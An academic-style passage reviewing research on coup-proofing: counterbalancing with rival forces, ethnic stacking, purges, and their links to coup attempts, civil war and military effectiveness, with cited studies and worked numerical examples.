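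The curve may reflect who could stop a plot. If a country has two equal forces, plotters in one face an equally strong opponent, but if it has six small ones, no single force can block a determined coalition, and each may wait for the others to act. Idi Amin's move against Milton Obote in Uganda fits this explanation. According to *The Shield & Sword of the State?* (Choulis 2021), the security forces were too fragmented to respond, and the government had no dominant paramilitary force on its side. However, a single case cannot show where the turning point lies, and few countries have armed forces divided evenly enough to score well above 2.

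Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, tested whether findings like these hold when the other variables in the model change. Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and a result can appear or disappear depending on which of them a model includes. Gassebner and colleagues used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They kept seven common variables in every model and tested each remaining candidate with every combination of up to three others, running more than three million regressions in total.

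The effective number of forces was not a robust predictor of coups. It was significant at the 5 per cent level in only 1.11 per cent of the 32,564 regressions that allowed for differences between world regions. In the 20,871 regressions that compared each country with itself over time, the share was 25.5 per cent, but the average estimate was still close to zero. No other characteristic of the military was robust either, but slow economic growth was. Powell, by contrast, had concluded that the military's characteristics matter far more than the economy.

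Gassebner and colleagues warn that a variable may matter even if it fails their test, and their figures support this. In the regional models, the typical standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, was 0.07 percentage points a month. Two standard errors over twelve months come to about 1.7 percentage points. Powell and Thyne list 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, or seven or eight a year. If there were 150 countries, the yearly risk for each was roughly 5 per cent on average. An additional effective force could therefore change that risk by about a third without these models reliably detecting it. The models also cover only whether an attempt occurred, so they leave open whether counterbalancing helps to defeat coups.

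Four of the 42 earlier studies that Gassebner and colleagues catalogue used the effective number: those by Powell, by Böhmelt and Pilster, by Bell and Sudduth, and by Houle. Bell and Sudduth found fewer coup attempts where the effective number was higher. Houle found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Coups that fail more often but still happen

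De Bruin found that coup attempts are no rarer against rulers who counterbalance, but they fail more often. She also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She considered whether the army's strength might explain the lower success rate. It probably does not, because military strength correlated only weakly with either counterbalancing or coup success, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

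At first sight the findings fit together badly, because officers should be less willing to attempt a coup that will probably fail. Gassebner and colleagues describe the choice with a simple formula. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the value of a successful coup to the plotters and *C* the value of a failed one (a negative number), a coup is worth

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*,

and officers attempt it if this exceeds the value of leaving things as they are. Suppose that *B* is 10, *C* is −10 and the officers' present situation is worth 1. With a 60 per cent chance of success, a coup is worth 2, and they go ahead. If a new guard reduces the chance to 50 per cent, a coup is worth 0, and they stay in barracks. But if the guard also takes the army's money and prestige, so that the officers' present situation is now worth −1, they attempt the coup after all and fail more often than before.

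This is close to De Bruin's own explanation, that the army resents its new rival. Officers who expect to lose from a new guard may also have reason to act early, because a guard that has been established but has few trained men threatens the army's future and cannot yet defend the ruler.

If the findings are right, a ruler who counterbalances faces more danger in the first year but less later. As an invented example, suppose that the yearly chance of a coup attempt is 5 per cent and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling to a coup each year. If a counterweight reduces the success rate to 35 per cent, the chance of falling drops to 1.75 per cent in an ordinary year. If the chance of an attempt rises to 8 per cent in the first year, the chance of falling that year is 2.8 per cent. With these figures, a ruler who survives the first year would soon be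 better off. De Bruin told Hamilton College that the lower success rate helps to explain why leaders keep using counterbalancing, although counterbalancing also makes an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

#### What makes attempts fail

Counterbalancing could defeat coups in two ways. It may make it harder for plotters to coordinate, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and an army officer cannot easily sound out the head of the presidential guard. Or it may give soldiers in the other forces a reason to resist, because they expect to lose their positions if the coup succeeds. The plotters can promise to keep a rival force, but the promise is hard to believe, because once in power they would have good reason to disband a force that the deposed ruler might use to return. Rulers in the formal models face the same problem when they promise future pay to soldiers they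 may no longer need.

De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see whether coordination or resistance was the main obstacle. Coordination problems would mean that plotters could not bring in other forces or agree on a plan, while resistance would mean that another force fought them or seemed about to. She found much more evidence of resistance. In Kenya in 1982, for example, the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, helped crush an attempt by members of the air force to overthrow Daniel arap Moi.

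However, the evidence on coordination is weaker than it looks because all sixteen cases were attempted coups. Plotters who could not coordinate would often have given up before anyone outside the conspiracy noticed, so their plots would not be in the sample. The main reason to discount this objection is that rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer coup attempts in De Bruin's data. They should face fewer if barriers to coordination stopped many plots at an early stage.

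How easily officers can contact each other may still matter in other settings. Choulis cites a study by Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster which found that military academies increased the risk of a coup, apparently because they help officers build networks. This counts against Quinlivan's suggestion that thorough military education makes a regime safer.

A second chain of command can protect a ruler by resisting a coup, but only if the people in it expect to be worse off under the plotters. A guard whose officers could serve the next government on the same terms may stand aside, even if its barracks and radios are separate from the army's.

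#### Militias, guards and police

The type of force seems to affect how the army reacts. The Strategy Bridge reports that when De Bruin divided her data by type of force, new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and new militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Guards and police may still raise the risk, since rulers create each type of force only occasionally and the estimates for some types may be too imprecise to reveal an effect.

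She also compared four leaders who created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966, after he set up a presidential guard, and Modibo Keita of Mali in 1968, after he developed a popular militia. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. The comparison suggests that the army resents some rivals more than others. A plausible reason is that police have their own work, while a guard or an armed militia looks more like a replacement for the army.

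Mali fits the statistical results better than Ghana does, because across the whole sample new militias were associated with more coup attempts and new presidential guards were not. Ghana's coup may also have had an ethnic cause. Choulis describes it as a pre-emptive move led by Ewe officers, who acted because Nkrumah was trying to create units from his own ethnic group as well as paramilitaries loyal to the government. Objections to the recruits' ethnicity, to the new organisations or to both could have led the officers to stage the same coup.

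Cuba is also hard to compare with the other cases because Castro had just won a guerrilla war alongside his commanders. If Meng and Paine's argument about rebel leaders is right, he could make credible bargains with them whatever kind of police he built. With only four cases that differ in several ways, the comparison can suggest why the type of force might matter, but it is weak evidence that it does.

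### Secret police and a combined measure

Secret police try to stop coups at the planning stage, whereas presidential guards and paramilitary police mostly act once a coup has begun. The evidence that secret police reduce coup attempts is accordingly stronger. Choulis finds that autocracies with secret police are less likely to experience an attempt. He argues that secret police reduce both the opportunity and the willingness to stage a coup, because they watch officers, arrest dissidents and weaken ties between soldiers and discontented groups outside the army.

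Both this result and De Bruin's finding about new intelligence services could be correct, though they seem to contradict each other. Choulis compares regimes that have secret police with regimes that do not, whereas De Bruin looks at the year after a ruler creates a service. An established agency may have informers throughout the officer corps, while a new one has few informers but already threatens the officers it will watch.

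Jin reasoned that any single indicator captures only part of what a regime does, so he combined sixteen yes-or-no indicators for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. Eight concern security forces, six record whether civilians or serving officers hold various cabinet posts, and the other two record purges and cuts in military spending. He left out long-standing democracies, where coups are very rare.

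In Jin's model, the indicators reflect an underlying level of coup-proofing, *Θ*, that nobody can observe directly. The chance of finding a given indicator in a given country and year is

exp[*α*(*Θ* + *β*)] / (1 + exp[*α*(*Θ* + *β*)]),

where *β* shows how common the indicator is and *α* how sharply it separates high levels of coup-proofing from low ones. Educational researchers use the same kind of model to estimate a student's ability from answers to easy and hard questions. Militarised police turned out to be an easy question, since they exist even in regimes with low scores. An independent counterweight near the capital was a hard one.

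Scores in the sample ran from −1.79 to 1.89. A one-point rise was associated with about 35 per cent lower odds of a coup attempt, or 44 per cent when Jin compared each country only with itself. The odds of a successful coup were also roughly a third lower, but only the association with attempts remained significant after he controlled for democracy and income per head. Jin therefore has stronger evidence that coup-proofing prevents attempts than that it prevents successful coups, the reverse of De Bruin's result.

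It is hard to tell from Jin's estimate how well counterbalancing works, because more than a third of the indicators concern the cabinet. Military regimes, whose ministers are often officers, had the lowest average scores. Many of the studies that Gassebner and colleagues catalogue find such regimes especially prone to coups, for reasons that may have little to do with guards or police. A successful coup also tends to put officers into ministries, which lowers the country's score afterwards. When Jin removed the cabinet posts least connected with security, the association between higher scores and fewer coups held only in models that compared each country with itself over time.

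His purpose was also different, because he was testing the new scale. He reasoned that a valid measure of coup-proofing should be associated with fewer coups. Someone who doubts that coup-proofing works could not accept that premise and would need evidence for the scale's validity that did not depend on coups.

### Which rulers counterbalance, and when

All of these studies face the selection problem: rulers who fear coups coup-proof more, so a plain comparison gives a misleading estimate of the effect. Suppose there are 100 coup-prone countries, where the yearly chance of an attempt is 10 per cent, and 100 stable ones, where it is 2 per cent. A counterweight reduces the risk by a fifth everywhere, to 8 and 1.6 per cent. If 80 of the coup-prone countries and 20 of the stable ones have counterweights, those 100 countries will average 6.7 attempts a year, and the 100 without them 3.6. Counterweights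 will appear to nearly double the risk, even though they lower it in every country that has them.

The bias can also run the other way, so that a simple comparison exaggerates the benefit, if mainly secure rulers create rival forces. Creating one is dangerous when the army is strong enough to prevent it, so the most threatened rulers may not dare to try. Jin notes that scholars disagree about whether rulers take such measures when the risk of a coup is rising or falling.

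The usual remedies help only in part. Allowing for income, growth and past coups removes differences that researchers can measure. Comparing each country with itself removes lasting differences between countries, including unmeasured ones. Neither method accounts for a fear of coups that grows in a particular year. If the risk in the example's coup-prone country doubled from 10 to 20 per cent just as the ruler created a guard, the guard would cut it to 16 per cent but would seem to have raised it from 10. Powell's selection model doesn't solve this problem either, because it corrects for which plotters go ahead but doesn't explain why some rulers have a guard.

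De Bruin's finding about new forces is particularly vulnerable to reverse causation, since a president who hears rumours of a plot may set up a guard and then face the plotters months later. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges this possibility and says her data cannot rule it out. Her finding that attempts fail more often when rulers counterbalance is somewhat safer. If rulers set up guards when conspiracies are strong, those conspiracies should succeed more often, so the guards' true effect may be larger than the estimate.

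The timing of coups also raises doubt about whether creating new security forces provokes coup attempts. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (2015), which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that plotters tend to strike either just after a change of ruler or when a leader has held office for a very long time. New rulers have good reason to reorganise their security forces. If they often do so soon after taking office, coup attempts would follow the creation of new forces even if those forces did not provoke them.

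Researchers can use colonial history to separate counterbalancing from a ruler's present fears. *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2021) shows that former French colonies counterbalance more than other countries. France had raised gendarmes and other paramilitary units across its empire to police the population. Colonial governments did not need these units against coups, because France guaranteed their security, but the new states inherited them and used them to counterbalance the army. Countries without such units tended to have stronger armies, which discouraged or forcibly prevented the creation of rival forces. Mehrl and Choulis illustrate the difference by comparing Côte d'Ivoire with Ghana, a former British colony.

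Some rulers therefore had a counterweight because they inherited it from a colonial power, not because they expected a coup. An inherited force may also provoke less resentment than a new one, since the army has never known a time without it. But simply comparing former French and British colonies would not isolate the effect of these forces. From 1960 until the mid-1990s, France's policy was to intervene in Africa on its own. It then reduced its military presence and cooperated more with other countries. Some researchers think the earlier policy protected governments from coups, but others find that former French colonies had more coups than former British ones.

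### Why the results disagree

The main estimates differ in their measures, periods and definitions of success:

| Source | Sample | Measure of counterbalancing | Coup attempts | Coup success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012) | World, 1961–2000 | Effective number | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| | | Paramilitary forces | Fewer | Attempts less likely to succeed |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Effective number | Lowest risk at about two equal forces | No clear effect |
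| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952–2011 | Effective number | No robust effect | Not tested |
| De Bruin | 110 countries, 1960–2010 | Forces outside military command | Not fewer; more likely in the year after a new force | Attempts less likely to succeed |
| Jin | 76 countries, 1965–2005 | Sixteen indicators, including civilian ministers | Fewer | Fewer successful coups, but not after further controls |

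Jin's last column counts successful coups among all country-years, while De Bruin's concerns the share of attempts that succeed. A coup-proofing measure that halved the number of attempts without changing their success rate would also halve the number of successful coups. It would therefore appear effective by Jin's definition but not by De Bruin's.

Studies find that counterbalancing makes attempts fail when they measure forces separate from the army, as Powell does with paramilitaries and De Bruin with counterweights. They find no such effect when they use the effective number, which can rise when a country expands its marines. This difference fits the idea that coups fail because soldiers in another organisation have something to lose, since marines under the same ministry may have little reason to fear the new rulers. The evidence is only indirect, however, because the studies also differ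 in countries, years and methods. In a review of De Bruin's book, the economist Jerg Gutmann, one of Gassebner's co-authors, suggested comparing the old and new measures to see exactly how the results for coup success change. He thought her finding on attempts was consistent with his own scepticism that counterbalancing prevents coups.

Studies agree less about coup attempts. Two of those that find fewer attempts, Choulis's on secret police and Jin's, include methods that work before a coup begins, such as surveillance and the removal of suspect officers. De Bruin's measure emphasises armed units that can fight a coup. Informers may deter or break up plots, while guards mainly defeat coups that have begun, although Powell's result for paramilitaries does not fit this division.

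Coup rates per country-year also do not measure a ruler's risk of falling to a coup during his time in office. Albrecht found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent after 1950, but that this risk stayed the same, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Both can be true if rulers last longer. For example, suppose a country has six rulers in thirty years, three of whom fall to coups, and then two rulers in the next thirty, one of whom does. Coups have become a third as frequent, but half the rulers still fall to one. On this account, coup-proofing ends the rapid succession of coups and keeps rulers in office longer, but does not make their rule much less likely to end in a coup.

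The samples in these studies end between 1999 and 2013, before the recent run of coups in Africa. De Bruin counted coup attempts in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar in 2021. Estimates that depend heavily on data from the 1960s and 1970s, when many armies and presidential guards were only a few years old, may not apply to countries where both have existed for half a century.

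## Studies of ethnic recruitment, purges and civil war

Most statistical studies of counterbalancing count a country's separate armed forces but do not cover who serves in them. Ethnic stacking and purges change who serves in the army. Much of the research on these methods deals with Africa, where colonial governments often recruited soldiers from different regions than the first presidents came from. Researchers have paid particular attention to the people who lose out. Officers who expect to be dismissed may stage a coup while they still command troops, and a group that has lost its place in government may take up arms.

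### Why a shared identity might make officers loyal

A ruler usually knows more about officers from his own ethnic group than about others. He may know their families, and relatives can vouch for them or put pressure on them, so promises are easier to enforce. These officers also risk dismissal if he falls, and may fear worse where politics has already turned violent. After Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, his men killed thousands of Acholi and Langi soldiers, whom they took for Obote's supporters.

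Officers who fear revenge have good reason to fight a revolt or a coup by outsiders, but much less reason to oppose a coup by one of their own, which would leave their group in power and might bring them promotion. Ethnic stacking should therefore protect a group's hold on power better than it protects the particular ruler.

### The officers who lose their places

To build such an army, a ruler has to pass over, transfer or dismiss officers who already command troops. These officers can usually tell what is planned, because the academy admits different cadets and promotions start going to men from the ruler's home region. They have fewer allies in command each month they wait, so if they are going to attempt a coup, they have reason to act early.

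Harkness, in *When Soldiers Rebel*, makes this argument about African armies and extends it to leaders who dismantle an army that a predecessor stacked. On this view, a mixed army may be calm, and so may one that a single group has dominated for decades, but changing from one to the other is dangerous because it threatens officers who are still armed. A test of the argument therefore has to record when leaders start to alter the officer corps, not just its ethnic balance in a given year.

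Uganda is an example of a ruler building an ethnic army. Obote narrowed the ethnic base of the officer corps, and Amin, who commanded the army, staged a coup before Obote could act against him. Obote was poorly placed to stop him. Powell mentions Obote's complaint that even he did not know the size and composition of the army under Amin.

Harkness's history of Kenya covers the dismantling of an ethnically stacked army. Jomo Kenyatta, the first president and a Kikuyu, had stacked the armed forces with members of his own group. When he died in 1978, his vice-president, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, inherited commanders with ties to another group. Moi began by purging the high command, and he replaced Kenyatta's appointees in the army, the police and the provincial administration with Kalenjins. A failed air force coup followed in August 1982, the only coup attempt in Kenya's history.

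The timing fits Harkness's argument better than the plotters do. Their leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, was a Luo and only a senior private, not the displaced Kikuyu commander one would expect from the argument. Moi's purge may have created an opening for people with older grievances. Mwai Kibaki, a Kikuyu who became president in 2002, later replaced Moi's appointees in the same institutions with Kikuyus, and nobody attempted a coup. Changing an army's ethnic makeup may still be dangerous on average.

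### Exclusion from government and the risk of rebellion

People pushed out of government who fail to stage a coup, or never get the chance, may still have followers in their home region. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) asks why African rulers shut ethnic groups out of government even though this makes civil war more likely. He argues that people who seize power together each keep loyal followers inside the security forces as protection against the others. Those followers could also be used to take over, and according to a note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), nobody can credibly promise not to use them that way. Each partner then has a reason to remove the others before they remove him.

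Roessler combined the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which records ethnic groups' access to central government, with his own data on the ethnicity of the people behind coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa. He found that excluding a group makes it less likely to stage a coup but more likely to rebel. Rulers were also significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them to power than other groups in government. In the first three years after such a purge, the former allies and their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime.

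A ruler could rationally accept these odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allies inside the government attempt a coup in 8 per cent of years and succeed half the time, and that their group rebels in 0.5 per cent of years and topples the ruler in one rebellion out of ten. The ruler's yearly chance of falling is about 4 per cent. Now suppose that excluding the group reduces coup attempts to 2 per cent of years and increases rebellions sixteenfold, to 8 per cent. The ruler's chance of falling drops to 1.8 per cent, while the country's chance of a civil war within three years rises from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent. The ruler is safer because rebellions usually start far from the palace and so succeed less often than coups, which start close to it, but most of the harm from a civil war falls on other people.

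Sudduth, reviewing this research, gives several reasons why excluded groups become more dangerous. Former insiders know how to organise, and they can trade their knowledge of the government to neighbouring states for money and weapons. Ordinary members of the group may join them for protection if the army starts to treat everyone from the region as a suspect. The government also loses the local leaders who kept the region loyal and passed on information about rebels. It may lose control of territory as well, because ethnic groups often live close together.

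Roessler later developed the argument in a book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, which Bleck (2020) reviews. The statistical part covers 35 African countries, and Roessler also interviewed politicians from all the relevant factions in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Bleck, he treats the outbreak of what he calls Africa's Great War as a typical case. Laurent Kabila had taken power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops and Congolese Tutsi. In July 1998 he dismissed his Rwandan chief of staff and ordered the Rwandan soldiers to leave. Within days his former allies began a rebellion in the east with Rwanda's support.

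The selection problem affects the figure of sixteen too. If Kabila's partners were already preparing to turn on him, they might have rebelled even if he had kept them. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* treats this as reverse causation, since governments decide whether to share power based on the threat they expect from a challenger. The bias could also go the other way if rulers mainly exclude groups they think are too weak to fight.

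In *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012) examined the ethnicity of African cabinet ministers since independence. They found that coalitions are large and that groups hold posts, even in the most powerful ministries, roughly in proportion to their share of the population. But the makeup of a cabinet is weak evidence of who could stage a coup, since a ruler can share out ministries and still reserve the key commands for relatives, as Quinlivan described.

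Civil war can restore some of the coup risk that exclusion removes. According to Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, coup attempts are about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, and nearly a quarter of all attempts since 1950 took place during one. In the invented example, a war would raise the yearly chance of a coup attempt after exclusion from 2 to about 3.6 per cent, which is still less than half the original 8 per cent. Sudduth and the political scientist Curtis Bell also found that wartime attempts succeed less often, perhaps because desperate officers accept worse odds.

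### Why rulers purge when a coup is less likely

A ruler may hold back from purging his officers when he fears them most, because officers strong enough to overthrow him can also resist dismissal. In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested both him and Sharif.

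Rulers usually purge officers in public, even though secrecy would give the officers less chance to respond. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) therefore uses a model in which officers see exactly what the ruler is doing and can respond.

Let *p*₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p*₂ the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the officers alone. A purge of severity *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂ / (1 + *c*). It takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while and new appointees have yet to gain control. Let *π* be the value of power to whoever wins it by force, which is less than its full value because fighting is wasteful. Officers who strike now can expect *p*₁*π*. If they wait, the ruler will later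 offer them just enough to prevent a coup, which comes to *p*₂*π* / (1 + *c*). They put up with the purge as long as

*p*₂ / (1 + *c*) ≥ *p*₁.

Suppose that a coup would normally succeed half the time, but only a fifth of the time this year, and that *π* is 0.8. The officers will tolerate any purge up to a severity of 1.5. A purge of that severity makes their temporary weakness permanent by reducing their later chance of success to a fifth as well. Their share of the spoils then falls from 0.40 to 0.16. The ruler gains the difference, so he carries out the purge if it costs him less than 0.24. If a coup would succeed half the time this year too, the officers will not tolerate any purge, and the ruler does best to leave them alone.

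The model explains why officers may not resist when a ruler removes their colleagues. It does not explain Sharif's mistake, because in the model everyone knows both probabilities and no ruler provokes a coup by purging. Rulers who do provoke one have presumably misjudged how much support the dismissed officer still has.

To test the idea, Sudduth needed to know when officers are temporarily weak. She argues that they are weak just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support the new ruler, so an officer guessing what others will do would expect a second attempt to fail. As months pass, the coup becomes a poorer guide to what other officers think, and plotting becomes easier again.

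Sudduth used news reports and histories to record purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a purge when a ruler dismissed or demoted officers, or civilians at the top of the security forces, who were popular enough to be a threat, opposed his policies or were suspected of plotting. She left out the punishment of officers who had fought against the ruler during the coup that brought him to power, because including it would have made the result almost automatic. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

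Leaders who had come to power by a coup did begin with a lower risk of being overthrown by one. She estimates that in the first year their odds of losing power to a coup were about a third of those of other leaders, and their odds of purging the armed forces were about three times as high. The difference in coup risk faded after about three years, and the difference in purges after about six. Leaders who had come to power in other ways were least likely to purge at the start, when their risk of being overthrown by a coup was highest. These leaders may partly explain Albrecht's finding that plotters in the Middle East often strike just after a change of ruler.

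She also compared each leader's estimated risk of overthrow with the usual level in the same country. When the yearly risk fell by two percentage points, the odds of a purge were roughly a fifth higher, and rulers were more likely to target senior officers when the risk was low. Countries where the risk was usually high did not have more purges and, if anything, had fewer.

Sudduth's results give little support to the idea that rulers are safe early on because they purge, rather than purging because they are safe. When she allowed for purges in the same year, the early safety of coup leaders remained, and purges themselves had no clear association with overthrow. Rulers with more purges behind them were, if anything, more likely to carry out another, so they do not seem to stop because they run out of rivals. However, these tests are about timing and do not show that purges keep rulers in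 power in later years.

Sudduth presents her finding as a challenge to Roessler, who holds that new rulers purge their allies because those allies are the greatest danger, but the two accounts may be closer than this suggests. In her model, the ruler purges most severely when officers are weak now and will be strong later, so he needs both the opportunity she stresses and the long-term threat Roessler stresses. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, find that dictators are more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who obtained their posts from a position of strength and have useful connections, which fits either account.

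A purge in Sudan went nearly as the model predicts. After Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969, he dismissed three officers from the group that had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, staged a coup anyway, but loyal forces and officers who had refused to join him fought back, and Nimeiry had the leaders executed. More generally, the odds of a purge were about twice as high under rulers who had already survived a failed coup, which reveals a ruler's enemies and shows others that he can defeat them.

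Sudduth dropped ten countries, including North Korea and Afghanistan, for lack of information, so the sample leaves out some of the most secretive regimes. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may confuse purges with ordinary reshuffles, and that it is not always clear whether a new post is a punishment or a reward.

Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016), in *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict*, find that autocracies that have had a civil war are less likely to return to war after purging senior officers. They suggest that a purge deters rebels by showing that the regime is strong enough to remove powerful people. But if rulers mostly purge when they are already strong, as Sudduth's account of timing suggests, peace would tend to follow purges even if the purges did nothing.

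### More forces and more civil wars

Roessler's argument concerns the people a ruler pushes out, whereas Powell's argument about risk substitution concerns the forces that remain. A ruler who divides the army and gives the best equipment to units that guard the capital has less to send against rebels. As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, he may prefer to tolerate a distant rebellion.

Powell tested this on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. He counted a new civil conflict when fighting between the government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in a year, and measured coup-proofing by the effective number of forces. With other characteristics held at typical values, the estimated risk rose as follows:

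| Effective number of forces | Chance of a new conflict in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

The last column was calculated by compounding and is not part of Powell's results. The lower rows also describe unusual countries. An army of 100,000 with a guard of 25,000 has an effective number of only 1.47, and the same estimates would put its yearly risk at about 1.4 per cent. Most rulers who add a palace guard therefore raise the effective number by much less than going from one force to three would.

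The estimate is also uncertain. Each additional effective force was associated with about 73 per cent higher odds of a new conflict, but the margin of error runs from about 6 per cent higher odds to nearly triple the odds. Powell calculated that margin in seven ways, and the result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in four of them and only at the looser 10 per cent level in the other three.

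Because of the selection problem, Powell's data cannot show that dividing the armed forces causes civil war. A government that expects a rebellion may raise a gendarmerie or a militia to deal with it, so the effective number would rise before the war without having caused it. His controls, which include income, terrain, population, ethnic division and conflict in the previous year, do not capture such expectations.

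The mechanism is also untested. Sudduth points out in a review that Powell measures only whether a conflict begins, not how well coup-proofed armies fight rebels. Rulers who divide their forces often also purge particular groups, whose anger could start a war even if the army fought well. Powell thinks that dismissing soldiers probably encourages rebellion at least as much as dismissing politicians, and regrets that data on the composition of African armies are poor.

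Coups also complicate the count of civil conflicts, because a coup that kills 25 people can itself be recorded as one. Powell estimates the yearly chance of a new conflict at 1.3 per cent without a coup attempt and 7.7 per cent with one. He controls for coup attempts and describes their link to conflict only as an association.

His examples make the argument more plausible than the regression does on its own. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone gave a paramilitary unit modern weapons and Cuban advisers, purged soldiers he suspected and eventually disarmed the regular army. He ruled for 17 years and left office peacefully. The rebellion that led to the state's collapse began in 1991, under his successor. Rulers who expect to be gone before a civil war starts have little reason to take that risk into account.

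Mali had an army of 7,300 alongside 4,800 paramilitaries, including the presidential guard known as the Red Berets. The country had no coup from 1991 to 2012, which Powell takes as a sign that coup-proofing worked, but it kept having trouble with rebels. In 2012 soldiers angry about the war against those rebels overthrew the president, and the Red Berets tried and failed to reverse the coup. If weakness against the rebels led to the coup, dividing its forces protected Mali only temporarily.

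An earlier study, *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012), suggests that the ruler's fear matters as well as the structure of the armed forces. Authoritarian governments were more likely to face an insurgency when extensive counterbalancing coincided with a high risk of a coup. This fits the idea that frightened rulers tolerate rebels, since a ruler with divided forces but little fear of his officers would be freer to strengthen the army when a rebellion began. The finding would also fit a simpler explanation, that unstable countries have more coups, more guards and more rebels.

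### Why stacking lasted in some countries and provoked revolt in others

Ethnic stacking has lasted for decades in several countries. Alawite officers dominated Syria's forces under both Asads. In Togo, Gnassingbé Eyadéma filled the army with men from his Kabye group and ruled from 1967 until his death in 2005, when his son succeeded him. Moi survived the 1982 coup attempt in Kenya and governed for another twenty years. The contrary cases are Uganda, where Obote fell in 1971, and perhaps Ghana, where Nkrumah fell in 1966.

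How a ruler acquired the army probably explains part of the difference. Obote had to reshape an existing officer corps whose commander had his own following. Yoweri Museveni, who took power in Uganda in 1986 at the head of a rebel army, brought his own officers and had fewer people to displace. This is close to Meng and Paine's argument about rebel leaders and also fits Sudduth's, since Museveni had just shown every potential plotter that he could win. Moi did not come to power this way, but the failure of the 1982 coup gave him a similar advantage, which he used to disband the air force.

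*The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance* (2011) compares Zambia and Uganda, focusing on whether the ethnic makeup of the government matches that of the army. More than a third of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa have avoided military coups, and the article argues that this is most likely when the government and army favour the same ethnic groups or when both are balanced. In a mismatch, one group controls the government while another controls the army. By this reasoning, stacking the army with one group is dangerous until it is complete, and so is an election that gives a stacked army a president from a group it doesn't favour. A balanced army offers the same protection without the risky transition, provided the government is balanced too.

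Rulers who avoid coups can still face revolts. Museveni's government fought the Lord's Resistance Army in northern Uganda for about two decades, and Sudduth's review cites research that blames the army's poor performance partly on his preference for loyal officers. He could tolerate that performance because the rebels never came close to taking the capital. The same policy would have been far more dangerous against a stronger excluded group. Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that rulers share power when both their own group and a rival group could credibly threaten to retake the state if shut out. The ruler then accepts a higher risk of a coup to avoid a war he might lose, and his own group's strength deters the rival from seizing full control.

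*Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which uses data on 137 states from 1946 to 2013, likewise argues that sharing power with groups capable of violence lowers the risk of rebellion but leaves the risk of a coup in place. If so, stacking should last longest where the excluded groups are too weak or too scattered to fight for the capital. This is hard to check from the surviving cases alone, because a government that has excluded its rivals for thirty years has also had that long to weaken them. A fairer test would use evidence from before the ruler began to stack the army, such as how many followers each group could mobilise and how far they lived from the capital.

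## Wartime performance of coup-proofed armies

An army that struggles against rebels should struggle even more against a foreign army with tanks, artillery and trained officers. Many rulers accept the risk of fighting badly in a war because a coup is the more urgent danger. Talmadge points out that a coup can remove a ruler within hours, whereas even a full-scale invasion usually leaves some time to adapt.

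Military effectiveness is how well a force turns its troops and weapons into results in battle. It is different from winning, since Germany fought well in both world wars but lost, and the Soviet Union fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 but won. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, divides it into three abilities: holding units together under fire, carrying out basic tactics competently, and combining different units in complex operations, which requires both coordination from above and initiative from below.

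### Four areas in which control weakens an army

In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) attributes differences in authoritarian armies' wartime performance to their policies on promotions, training, command and information. In each area, practices that help an army fight could also help it seize power.

Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, and some even remove officers for being competent. A commander who wins battles earns the trust of troops and fellow officers, which an officer would need to stage a coup. Powell reports that Sékou Touré of Guinea appointed illiterate soldiers as commanding officers. A poor commander may manage while a battle follows the plan, but will probably not know how to respond if something unexpected happens.

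Training matters most when different kinds of troops have to work together. Infantry protect armoured vehicles from enemies hiding at close range, and the vehicles' guns suppress enemy machine-gunners while the infantry move. The two have to practise the timing together. But a large exercise with live ammunition also gives officers an excuse to move armed units close to the capital, so rulers who fear a coup restrict such exercises or ban them.

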